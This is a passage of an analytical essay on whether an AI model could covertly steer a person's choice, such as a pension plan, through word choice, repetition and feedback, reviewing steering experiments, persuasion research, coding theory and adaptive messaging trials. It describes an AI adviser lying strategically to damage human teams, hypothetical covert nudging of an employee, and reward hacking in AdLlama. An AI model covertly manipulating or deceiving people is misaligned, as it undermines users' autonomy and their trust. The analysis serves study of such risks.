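A competition announced by Dan and Loewenstein provides the comparison that the adversary study lacks. Researchers could submit fixed or adaptive schedules for the 100-choice task, and the organisers tested them on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winning adaptive entry, which had two versions. People chose the target on 70.4 per cent of turns with one version and 69.2 per cent with the other, or 69.8 per cent overall. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two versions' lead over the best fixed schedule were 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points.

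According to *Behind RaCaS*, a post by one of the winners, the team's best fixed schedule reached roughly 64 per cent, not significantly different from the winning fixed schedule. It put the target's rewards early, and put the other option's rewards late or hid them on turns just after a reward, when people rarely switch. This schedule ignored people's choices, yet it achieved about 14 of the 20 percentage points by which the adaptive winner beat chance.

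Even the remaining 6 points may not be due to feedback alone, because the adaptive entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), also used a different idea. At first it rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, so that a person who kept choosing the target could work out the pattern. If she tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she returned to the target. A fixed schedule can also contain a pattern, but it can't stop the pattern when she switches.

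RaCaS had no fitted model of human choice. Its designers noticed, while trying out their fixed schedules on colleagues, that people liked to feel they had worked out the logic, and built the algorithm around that. RaCaS did as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on 484 people, although the two groups of participants weren't strictly comparable. This is the best evidence here that a crude model can be enough if it is right about what attracts people. But RaCaS was the best of many entries, and other teams presumably also had ideas that seemed sensible beforehand.

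Participants also varied widely around the average. The standard deviation, calculated from the figures that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report, is about 17 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target half the time or less.

The participants also had a dual control problem. People who settled on the target stopped checking the other option, so they missed its rewards and could not notice their mistake. Under RaCaS, those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Similarly, an employee who asks only about Plan A would never learn what she was missing, even if the assistant hid nothing from her.

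### Who resists, and how trust runs out

In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how people differ in their susceptibility to this kind of steering. They used a two-option task and a task in which people either pressed a key or left it alone. Instead of the sort of network Dezfouli and colleagues had used, they chose one with only four units, small enough for researchers to see how it works. They classed 36 per cent of people as resistant. People's behaviour before the steering began predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation.

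The resistant people had been nearly indifferent between the options beforehand. That seems odd, since a small push should matter most to someone who is evenly balanced. Perhaps these people paid little attention to rewards, so they had no strong preference before the steering and left the adversary few ways to influence them during it. An employee who is undecided after weighing both plans carefully differs from one who isn't really listening, but their replies might look alike.

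George and colleagues also argue that adversaries change the preference a person settles into, not just individual choices. In the two-option task, the model's settled preference after repeated failures to win moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these values are read as log-odds, the chance of choosing the option rose from about 44 to 75 per cent. However, a model fitted to choices made under unusual rewards might look different even if people still learned in the same way. George and colleagues propose their method as a way to detect covert steering in records of people's behaviour, but a system could also use it to identify the most susceptible people in advance.

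The adversary in those games gave no advice, so it couldn't lose people's trust that way. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied an adviser that could lose trust by giving bad advice. They put 75 students into 25 teams of three and gave each team an AI assistant to help answer 25 rounds of trivia questions. In each round, the students saw everyone's answers, discussed them and divided points among themselves and the AI. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

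For the first ten rounds, the AI gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time. After that, it gave wrong answers when it predicted they would do the most damage. When it gave a wrong answer, it agreed with the student who had been most accurate so far, provided this student was wrong in that round. It predicted the damage using one of two models of how the team would share out its points. One came from psychological research and predicted trust from each member's past successes and failures. The other was a neural network that was trained on data from the experiment and used the last five rounds to make its predictions.

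Teams facing the neural network scored significantly lower than they had in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). Teams facing the psychological model also scored lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). The psychological model had predicted how teams shared their points less accurately than simply assuming that everyone received an equal share.

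The comparison is imperfect because the two attackers also had different goals and planned different numbers of rounds ahead. No teams kept an honest AI for all 25 rounds, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop from the early rounds.

The teams came to distrust the AI and gave its answers steadily fewer points during the neural network's attack. In control terms, each exposed lie reduced the AI's authority, so a model that was accurate in round 11 would have overestimated that authority by round 25 if it had ignored the loss. Musaffar and colleagues say the students' distrust came too late to prevent the harm. They also stress that their method needs accurate and immediate information about who was right. Neither the pension assistant nor the employee has this information. Nobody will show her that "volatile" was the wrong word, so she has less reason to stop trusting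 the assistant than the students had.

### From rewards to words

A conversation has the same basic structure as the reward games. The system repeatedly acts and the person responds, pursuing her own goal without knowing the system's. But in the two-option task, the adversary's goal is a click on the target, so each response shows directly whether it succeeded. The adversary records these responses immediately and without error, 100 times per person. By contrast, the employee's six polite replies carry less than 0.04 bits each about which plan she favours, or less than a quarter of a bit in total.

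The games are also easier to model than conversations. All 484 people in the training data faced the same two squares, so what the network learned from them carried over to the next 157 people. Two conversations about pensions may have little in common beyond the topic. A person discussing pensions may also start with a settled view or ask a relative about the subject between turns, which doesn't happen with the squares. Simulated readers could provide more training data, but they often fail to match real ones.

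Success in the games means a high average over many choices. An adversary that succeeds 70 per cent of the time fails on about 30 of 100 turns, which hardly affects the outcome. The employee signs only one form, so the same success rate would leave a 30 per cent chance of failing altogether.

In one respect, though, the assistant is better placed than the adversary, because its reader can talk. If she writes that "steady" sounds dull, the assistant learns from one message what might otherwise take hundreds of replies to find out. The assistant also starts with a reasonable first guess about which word most readers would find more appealing, because a language model has learned from a vast amount of text how people use "flat" and "steady". That guess might be as useful to it as a hunch about patterns was to the designers of RaCaS. But such guesses can be wrong even about averages, as the researchers'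 prediction about fear words in Upworthy's headlines was.

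## What repetition adds

Even if the assistant knows that "steady" draws this employee toward Plan A, using the word once may move her by only a fraction of a point. The fourth premise of the closed-loop reply is that repetition makes up for this. Because the assistant's word choices all push her in the same direction and random influences don't, the combined effect of those choices should eventually outweigh the random influences. The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on assumptions that may not be true of people.

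### Pushes add up faster than noise

Suppose the assistant moves the employee 0.1 points toward Plan A at every step, while other causes shift her by 1 point per step at random. If every effect lasts and the random shifts are independent, then after n steps

total push = 0.1 × n

typical random drift = 1 × √n.

After one step, the drift is ten times the push. After 100 steps, both are 10 points, and there is an 84 per cent chance that she has moved toward Plan A overall. After 400 steps, the push is 40 points, the drift is 20, and the chance rises to 98 per cent.

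In general, repeated pushes of size a add up to as much as the drift from noise of size σ after (σ/a)² steps, so halving the push quadruples the number of steps. A single conversation is far too short for this. After six turns, the pushes total 0.6 points against a drift of 2.4, and the chance that she has moved in the intended direction is only 60 per cent. At one push per turn, the assistant would need 17 such conversations to make 100 pushes.

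The same formula implies that fewer messages are needed if each contains several pushes. If five word choices in one message added up to a push of 0.5 points, four messages would be enough to match the noise. The wording experiments don't settle whether the effects of near-synonyms add up this way. Like sending weekly emails in fixed wording, this approach doesn't require feedback.

### When effects fade

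Now suppose that every effect, whether it comes from the assistant or from chance, fades by a fraction λ at each step. The total shift and the random spread then level off at

shift = a / λ

spread = σ / √(2λ − λ²).

With a push of 0.1, noise of 1 and fading of 10 per cent per step, the shift levels off at 1 point and the spread at about 2.3, as they did for the employee whose habits pulled her back to a settled view. However many fading pushes there are, the shift never exceeds 0.44 times the spread, a ratio that lasting pushes would reach after 19 steps.

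The result depends on whether the assistant's effects fade faster than random influences do. If the assistant's effects lasted while random influences faded, the shift would exceed the 2.3-point spread after 23 steps. If the assistant's effects faded while random influences lasted, the shift would stop at 1 point and the random drift would keep growing.

In the large British study of AI persuasion, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, a loss of about 3 per cent a day if it was steady. At that rate, the total effect of one 0.1-point push a day would level off at about 3 points. But the loss probably isn't steady. At 3 per cent a day, only about 1 per cent of an effect would survive five months, whereas in the later experiments with debaters about 15 per cent of the AI's effect survived five to ten months. Part of a change in opinion seems to fade quickly and part seems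 to last much longer. Those conversations were full of arguments and facts, though, and a smaller share of the change might last if it came only from adjectives.

### When errors are shared

Averaging works best when errors are independent. If n errors each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

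Averaging 50 independent errors reduces the spread to 0.14 times that of a single error. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.2, the spread falls only to 0.46, so averaging all 50 helps less than averaging five independent errors. However many correlated errors are averaged, the spread stays above √0.2, or about 0.45. Errors in the employee's replies could easily be correlated, because every reply comes from the same person, whose manners and opinion of chatbots stay the same.

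Correlation is an even bigger problem when it affects her leaning rather than her replies. In the favourable case, 100 random shifts produced a typical drift of 10 points. If every pair of those shifts had a correlation of 0.2, the drift would be about 46 points. A steady pull in one direction, such as from a husband who brings up inflation every evening, would have this effect if it typically moved her 0.45 points a step, which is more than pushes of 0.1 points could offset.

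### What repeated exposure does to people

Experiments on repetition cast doubt on the assumption, used so far, that each push is as strong as the one before. Most of them concern the *illusory truth effect*, people's tendency to judge a statement truer if they have come across it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies of 31,184 people and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. When more than a week passed between the first exposure and the test, the estimate was 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.44). *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites evidence of an effect after a month.

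Few studies have used more than three repetitions. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 27 times. A week later they asked how true each statement seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. In their second experiment, with 57 people, new statements averaged 3.64, statements seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78, and those seen 27 times 4.87. The first showing raised the average rating by 0.62 points, about as much as the next 26 combined (0.61). A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, and the gains beyond nine showings were not statistically significant.

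If "steady" followed a curve like this, repetition would barely help overcome accumulating noise. With the first use worth 0.1 points, 100 uses would move the employee by about 0.7 points, instead of the 10 expected if every use had the same effect. The push would be largest relative to the random drift after about four uses, when it would still be only about an eighth of the drift.

The comparison is loose, because the illusory truth effect concerns belief in a statement. The employee already accepts that Plan A's income is steady, and believing it more firmly would not necessarily make her want the plan. Ye and colleagues also found that the effect nearly vanished, at 0.10 standard deviations, when people had to judge whether the statements were true on first reading them, and someone comparing pensions is probably also judging what she reads.

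Other findings are more encouraging for the assistant. It may not have to repeat the same word. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition and repeating the meaning in other words, although only 16 of their 366 results tested rewording. "Dependable" might therefore reinforce "steady". *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* suggests that repetition also pushes people in the same direction whatever their views.

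Repeated messages can also wear out, so that further exposure stops helping or starts to do harm. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people's attitude to an advertisement is most favourable after about ten exposures, while their recall of it rises linearly and doesn't level off before the eighth. A reader may therefore remember a word very well by the time it stops making the plan more attractive. Liking for unfamiliar things peaks after about 62 exposures, according to a meta-analysis that Hassan and Barber cite. Such different figures give little idea of where the peak would be for a near-synonym.

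One cause of wear-out is that repetition looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect persuasion, which lowered their belief. Hassan and Barber used a bare list of trivia, which gave people no such reason for suspicion, so their results may understate how soon repetition would fail in a conversation about pensions.

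The largest effects come from Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*. They showed biased content to 1,488 undecided American voters up to three times, on imitations of Google search, X and Amazon's Alexa. After one, two and three exposures, the number of people inclined to vote for the favoured candidate had grown by 14, 20 and 23 per cent on the search engine, by 50, 62 and 69 per cent on X, and by 72, 91 and 99 per cent on Alexa.

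The totals rose each time, but three exposures had only about one and a half times the effect of one. On Alexa, a near doubling may also have left few people to convert. Epstein and colleagues didn't preregister their methods. They also varied whole search results, posts and answers, which can contain new arguments. In their earlier work on Alexa, the share of people who suspected bias rose from 4.9 per cent after one answer to 40.7 per cent after six.

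### Why a reader is not a receiver

Error-correcting codes seem to show that enough redundancy can overcome almost any noise. Suppose a channel delivers each 0 or 1 correctly only 60 per cent of the time. If the sender repeats a digit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority, the result is right about 98 per cent of the time. Better codes encode many digits together in one long block. This channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which codes can make errors arbitrarily rare, is 0.029 bits per use, so a long enough block needs only about 35 uses per digit.

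Feedback does not raise this limit. Shannon (1956) proved in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* that feedback doesn't change the capacity of a memoryless channel, where the noise on each use doesn't depend on earlier uses. Even a sender who sees exactly what arrived can't reliably send more than 0.029 bits per use.

However, feedback can make the chance of a mistake fall very fast at rates below capacity. In *A Coding Scheme for Additive Noise Channels with Feedback* (1966), Schalkwijk and Kailath considered a sender who transmits a number and then learns the receiver's estimate without any noise. The sender transmits the remaining error, magnified to the transmitter's full strength, and the receiver uses it to correct the estimate. The process then repeats. If the signal is as strong as the noise, each round halves the variance of the error, so two rounds halve its standard deviation.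 Suppose a mistake at first requires an error of two standard deviations, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. Two rounds later it requires four, which happens about 6 times in 100,000, and after two more rounds it requires eight, which happens about once in 10¹⁵.

This scheme, which looks like the strongest form of the closed-loop reply, depends on perfect feedback. If the feedback is noisy, the sender misjudges the receiver's error and magnifies that misjudgement too. *The Gaussian Channel with Noisy Feedback* (Kim, Lapidoth and Weissman, 2007) showed that even the slightest feedback noise prevents linear schemes of this kind from communicating reliably at any positive rate. With a different scheme, errors still fall exponentially, but more slowly as the feedback gets noisier. The employee's polite replies are very noisy feedback, and the assistant cannot magnify a correction because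 its strongest permitted push is the word "volatile".

A more basic problem is that the employee doesn't know a message exists, so she isn't trying to decode one. A receiver knows the code, stores all 101 copies of a digit and compares them to recover what the sender meant. The employee may forget the first "steady" before she reads the tenth, or the tenth may irritate her. If she did work out from the pattern of adjectives that the assistant wanted her to choose Plan A, the covert steering would have failed.

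Shannon's theorem doesn't refute the closed-loop reply either. Capacity measures how many different messages can get through, but the assistant has only one aim. Readers also have memories, and feedback can raise the capacity of some channels that have memory. The coding analogy fits better in the other direction, from the employee to the assistant, because the assistant is trying to decode her replies. But she isn't encoding her leaning in them unless it asks which plan she prefers.

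### Repetition across a population

Spreading a push over many people avoids much of the flattening and wear-out, because each person needs to see the word only once or twice. But influences that people share can still make the total vary widely. The estimate of 7,900 extra sign-ups among 100,000 employees assumed that the chance influences on them were independent. If news about share prices gave those influences a correlation of just 0.01, the total would typically vary by about 4,000, instead of by a few hundred at most. The push would work as before, and a comparison group that read neutral words in the same week would reveal its effect, but nobody could predict the total reliably.

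Recent changes in spoken English may show a whole population shifting in response to repeated words. Researchers study speech because written text may come straight from a chatbot. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, had OpenAI's models rewrite texts by human authors and noted which words became more common; "delve" ranked first. They then transcribed 360,445 academic talks from YouTube and 771,591 podcast episodes, about 740,000 hours of audio.

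The researchers compared each favoured word with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of words that the models neither favour nor avoid. The mix had followed a similar trend to the favoured word before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it estimates how the word's use would have developed without ChatGPT. In the talks, "delve" rose significantly above its control (p = 0.010), and the gap was widest when the researchers set the turning point at the release date. Use of many other favoured words grew by about 25 to 50 per cent a year, while some didn't change. In podcasts, "delve" rose significantly in science and technology, business and education, but not in religion or sport.

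Yakura and colleagues interpret this as a causal effect of ChatGPT. That conclusion holds only if the control words would have kept tracking "delve" had ChatGPT never appeared, which nobody can check. Some speakers in the talks may also have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write. The podcasts are less open to this second problem, because the researchers kept only episodes with a real exchange between at least two speakers. The researchers say the mechanism remains unknown.

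Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, are more cautious about the cause. They compared about 11 million words of science and technology podcasts from before 2022 with a similar amount from after 2022, using equal numbers of episodes from each of 17 shows. The use of twenty words associated with AI rose by about 23 per cent overall, while the use of their synonyms barely changed. "Surpass" more than doubled, but "realm" and "crucial" fell significantly, and the rise in "delve" was not significant, perhaps because it occurred only a few dozen times in each period. Many of the AI-associated words had already been spreading before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. The study has no counterfactual, so it can't separate ChatGPT's influence from ordinary language change. In the Reuters Institute's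 *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that language models are more likely to be speeding up existing changes than causing them alone.

Other evidence makes an influence plausible but doesn't prove it. In *Language models and language change*, Trott suggests that such an influence would depend on whether many people use the models, whether the models write differently from humans, and whether users pick up the words they read. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which people adopted a conversation partner's vocabulary more readily when they believed the partner was a computer. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words became more common in news writing while matched words did not, but some journalists may simply have used AI to write.

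If ChatGPT did cause part of the rise, apparently no one intended it, and no system checked whether speakers had begun to say "delve". Such an open-loop effect would support the claim that redundancy across people can shift an average, but it would be little evidence that any one of them can be steered. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 10,000 words an episode, a listener would hear it about once in 23 episodes instead of once in 34. Picking up a word also doesn't necessarily mean that a speaker has changed her mind about anything.

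Even this shift may not last. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research, "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025. Anderson and colleagues speculate that writers started avoiding the word because they had noticed themselves using it more or had come to associate it with AI.

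## Learning from delayed and noisy outcomes

An employee's replies are weak evidence of what she thinks, but her signature shows which plan she chose. If the assistant found out who had signed for Plan A, it could learn from the outcome instead of guessing what polite messages meant. However, the employee may have changed by the time the assistant learns of her choice. Any of the assistant's words might have influenced her, and many other things also affect which plan she signs for. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

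### Old readings of a changed reader

The habits of the employee in the earlier example close 10 per cent of the gap between her current leaning and her settled view at each step. She keeps 90 per cent of any departure from that view after one step, and 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, after 20. Variance depends on the square of the departure, and 0.12 squared is about 0.015. Even if the assistant learned exactly what her leaning was 20 steps ago, it could therefore correct only about 1.5 per cent of the variance in her leaning now. The rest comes from things that have happened to her since.

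With a delay of 20 steps, the best possible correction would reduce her spread around her settled view only from 2.29 to 2.28 points. The assistant could correct 35 per cent of the variance with a delay of five steps, and 81 per cent with a delay of one. In the earlier model, she had no settled view to return to, so each shift lasted and a reading that was 20 steps old remained useful. A reader with stable habits needs less correction, but old readings are almost useless for correcting her.

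A delayed outcome can still teach the assistant lasting facts about her. If "steady" puts her off Plan A this month, it will probably put her off next month too. An outcome that arrives after 20 steps can therefore help the assistant learn which word to use, though it can't help with her mood on the day it arrives.

### Which word did it?

Suppose an assistant chooses between two near-synonyms in each of a conversation's 20 turns. It could make these choices in more than a million ways, but afterwards it learns only which of two plans the user signed up for, which is at most 1 bit of information. Identifying a single decisive choice among the 20 would take more than 4 bits. Working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit for a result is called *credit assignment*.

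Han, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback*, address this problem for companies that want to train chatbots on business results. Their example is a computer-controlled game character whose conversations are meant to keep people playing. They consider one player's decision to stay or leave unsuitable as direct feedback because too many personal circumstances affect it. Instead, they would compare two randomly chosen groups of players whose conversations with the character differ in only one round. If the groups' results differ significantly and the groups are large enough, the better version of that round becomes a training example. If not, the company discards the comparison or recruits more players.

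This method identifies the cause, but 20 rounds would need 20 separate tests. The assistant would need fewer conversations if it chose all 20 words at random and independently in each one, because every conversation would then count towards all 20 comparisons. The effects of the other 19 choices would add only a little noise to each comparison. This works if the effects add up. If "steady" helps only when the assistant hasn't already said "dependable", the assistant has to test combinations, and 20 choices form 190 pairs. It would also have to guard against false positives, since one in 20 words with no effect will typically pass the usual significance test.

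### How much data a small effect needs

Other influences on the outcome are easier to deal with in principle, because more data will average them out. Han and colleagues set out the standard formula for how much. With two equal groups and equal variation in each, the number of observations needed per wording is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, n is about 6,300, so comparing two wordings takes about 12,600 observations. An effect half as large would take four times as many.

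If one person had ten independent exchanges with the assistant every day, collecting that many would take nearly three and a half years. In practice it would take longer, because the person's mood on a given day would affect all ten exchanges, so they wouldn't be independent.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic because one person may vary less than people differ from one another. If her own variation and the error in reading her together amount to 10 points, and the choice of word makes a difference of 1 point, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations rather than 0.05. The assistant would then need about 3,100 exchanges, or ten months at ten a day, which is still too slow to help if the reader must return a form on Friday.

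A service with a million users, each having one exchange a day, would collect 12,600 observations in less than 20 minutes. If the outcome were a signature four weeks later, the full results would take just over four weeks, so for a service of this size the delay matters much more than the noise. But the data would show only an average effect, not how this employee responds.

### Between one reader and everybody

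The service could narrow this gap by sorting readers into types and learning the effect for each type. Ten types would require about 126,000 observations, which a million daily users would supply in three hours. The number of observations rises steeply as the types become more specific. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as whether a reader is over 50 and whether she has asked about fees, define 1,024 types and require about 13 million observations, or 13 days of data. Twenty traits define more than a million types and require about 13 billion observations, which would take the same service 36 years to collect.

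A statistician wouldn't normally treat each type or person as a separate problem. The usual method combines what a person's own data suggest with the average for people like her, and gives her own data a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is how much the word's true effect varies between people of her type, and s is the typical error in the estimate from her data alone. Suppose the effect varies by 0.05 standard deviations and she has had 100 exchanges, half with each word. Then s is 0.2, and her own data get a weight of about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent of the best guess about her comes from other people. Her own data wouldn't count for half until she had had 1,600 exchanges.

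The algorithm in *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, a pilot trial, first chose motivational messages based on participants' gender, age and stated preferences, then took account of their mood ratings and app use as these accumulated.

### AdLlama

Advertising comes closest to the conditions in which a system can learn wording from outcomes, because its audiences are huge and their responses are immediate. On Facebook, advertisers can enter an ad's text, have a language model suggest other versions, and choose which to run. Meta, which owns Facebook, originally trained this model to imitate well-written examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all current or former Meta employees, describes AdLlama, a version trained on how well past ads had performed.

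Their data came from advertisers who had written several texts for one advertisement and kept the image, title and intended audience the same, so the researchers could attribute a difference in *click-through rate*, the share of showings that lead to a click, to the text. They assembled about 7 million pairs of texts, with each text shown at least 2,000 times, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher rate. On pairs not used in training, it was right about 57 per cent of the time.

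That is only slightly better than guessing, but luck must have decided many of the pairs, so even a perfect judge of wording would often have picked the text that lost. If two texts had true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and were each shown 2,000 times, the better one would come out ahead only about 64 per cent of the time.

Jiang and colleagues then had the language model write advertisements, scored them with the reward model and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. A score that is right 57 per cent of the time can be useful here because training applies it many times.

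To test the result, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate. The ten-week trial, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, covered about 640,000 versions of advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7 per cent higher than the others (p = 0.0296). Their rate was about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the others, or two extra clicks for every thousand showings. The size of the gain is quite uncertain, since the reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from just under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent.

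Better wording may not explain the whole increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their advertisements, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing version more often. Having more versions could have raised the click-through rate even if the average version had been no better. The versions also differed by much more than a synonym, since the model could rewrite the whole text and stress a different selling point.

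Advertisers ultimately want purchases, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy. They used clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is far noisier. Detecting a 6.7 per cent rise in a click-through rate of 3.1 per cent takes roughly 113,000 showings of each text. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same relative rise in purchases would take about 5.8 million showings. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report only clicks, and the extra visitors may have bought less than usual.

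AdLlama's success is evidence that a model can slowly learn about a population, but the system did not steer individuals. The model was trained once, on old records, and received no feedback during the ten-week trial. The reward model scored each text regardless of who would read it, and a human advertiser had to approve every version before anyone saw it.

### Text messages that adapt to one person

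Health researchers have tried to adapt messages to individuals in trials where an algorithm chooses from a set of prewritten texts each day and adjusts its next choice based on how the person behaves. Data from a pill bottle or step counter arrive within about a day, so these systems have much better information than the pension assistant. Participants are also told the systems' purpose, and they have signed up because they want to change.

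*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the REINFORCE trial of 60 diabetes patients. For 29 of them, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the features of a daily message, such as whether to stress the benefits of taking medication or the harm of missing it. Over six months, these patients took 74.3 per cent of their doses, compared with 67.7 per cent among the 31 in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1).

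The control group received no messages about taking medication, so we can't tell from the trial whether adapting the messages helped. Any daily reminder might have worked equally well. Adherence was also much noisier than the researchers had planned for. They expected a standard deviation of 12.5 points across patients, but it was about 30. By the formula above, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 25 patients per group with the expected standard deviation and about 140 with the actual one.

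The DIAMANTE trial included a group that received messages at random. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, though the researchers had planned to recruit 276. Over 24 weeks, people whose messages were chosen by the algorithm increased their walking by an estimated 606 steps a day. The increase was 59 steps for those who got random messages and 136 for those who received only a weekly question about their mood.

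These gains may partly reflect the adaptive group returning to normal after a low start. It began with the fewest steps, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. By the trial's own estimates, it finished at about 3,800 steps a day, compared with 3,760 for the random group and 3,620 for the control group. Among the 105 people recruited online, the adaptive group's trend didn't differ significantly from the other groups' trends.

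A far larger trial, PEARL, gives a better idea of what adaptation adds. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers in the United States and analysed the 7,711 who met the entry criteria and had enough data. One group received no nudges. The other three received one a day for 60 days from the same stock of about 155 messages on six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise. The researchers picked themes and times at random for the first of these three groups. They used a questionnaire to find out what kept each person in the second from exercising, and sent more messages about those obstacles. An algorithm chose the theme and time for the third, and learned from how many steps people took in the following 24 hours.

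In the first month, relative to starting levels, the algorithm's group walked 218 more steps a day than the random group (about 0.11 standard deviations) and 238 more than the questionnaire group. Both differences were statistically significant. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, the leads shrank to 147 and 135 steps and were no longer significant. The algorithm's group still walked significantly more than people who got no nudges, by 210 steps a day.

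Messages chosen using a questionnaire about what holds people back did no better than random ones, whereas observing people's behaviour helped a little, at least for a month. This supports the closed-loop reply's claim that observation can make up for a poor model. But the algorithm mostly learned which messages suit which type of person, rather than learning about each person separately. It retrained every week on data pooled from everyone in its group, and people's earlier walking patterns, weight and age influenced its choices most.

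StayWell, a trial of messages for people with low mood or anxiety, took the opposite approach. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, gave each person in the adaptive group a separate statistical model that learned only from that person's data. Each day for 60 days, the model chose one of six kinds of advice or none, and one of three times of day, to raise the person's daily mood rating. The trial had 1,121 participants and compared this group with people who got random advice and people who were only asked for their mood.

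Depression scores fell by 27 per cent in the adaptive group, 23 per cent in the random group and 24 per cent in the group that got no advice. These differences weren't statistically significant. The differences in anxiety came close to significance (p = 0.053). Among people with mild depression, the adaptive group improved more than the random group, but the researchers looked for this only after the main comparison had shown no significant difference.

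The small amount of data probably explains much of the disappointing result. In 60 days, each person received about eight messages of each kind. With eight observations of each of two kinds, the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is 28 times the effect assumed for a choice of word. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that a model shared between participants might have worked better. PEARL's modest success with pooled data fits this suggestion, but the comparison is imperfect because one trial measured steps and the other symptoms.

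StayWell also shows the risk of crediting words with changes that would have happened anyway. Participants improved by about a quarter on average, whatever they were sent, so an assistant with no comparison group would have concluded that its advice was working. Recording their mood every day may have helped them, and people often join such trials when they feel worse than usual, so they tend to improve anyway.

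### When the proxy and the outcome part ways

In most of these systems, the algorithm optimized a proxy for the real goal. StayWell's algorithm was rewarded for higher mood ratings, when the aim was to reduce depression and anxiety. AdLlama was one step further removed, because it optimized predicted clicks, and clicks stood in for purchases. A proxy is available sooner and more often than the outcome, and without one a system may have almost nothing to learn from. But a wording that raises the proxy doesn't necessarily improve the outcome, even if the two usually go together.

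Suppose the pension assistant's proxy for success is whether the employee's next question is about Plan A, since employees who ask about a plan are generally more likely to choose it. Suppose also that calling Plan A's income "unvarying" instead of "steady" raises the share who ask about the plan from 50 to 60 per cent, because some of them aren't sure what the word means, but that this confusion lowers the share who sign for it from 50 to 48 per cent. The assistant would need about 385 conversations with each word to detect the increase in questions, but about 9,800 with each to detect the loss of signatures. It would therefore become confident that "unvarying" works better long before it could detect that the word reduces signatures.

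The harder a system optimises for a proxy, the more likely it is to find wordings of this sort. Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem while training AdLlama. The reward model's scores kept rising, but after a certain point the advertisements became repetitive or irrelevant because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this *overoptimisation* or reward hacking. The language model also tended to write overly long advertisements, so the researchers added a penalty for length. To decide when to stop training, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

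Asking people what they think of the messages is not a reliable safeguard. In PEARL's exit survey, 49 per cent of respondents who got no nudges said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, and 11 per cent rated the nudges' customisation favourably. Some may have been thinking of Fitbit's standard reminders, which everyone received. Among people who did get nudges, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weren't among the most important influences on the algorithm's predictions of how much they would walk.

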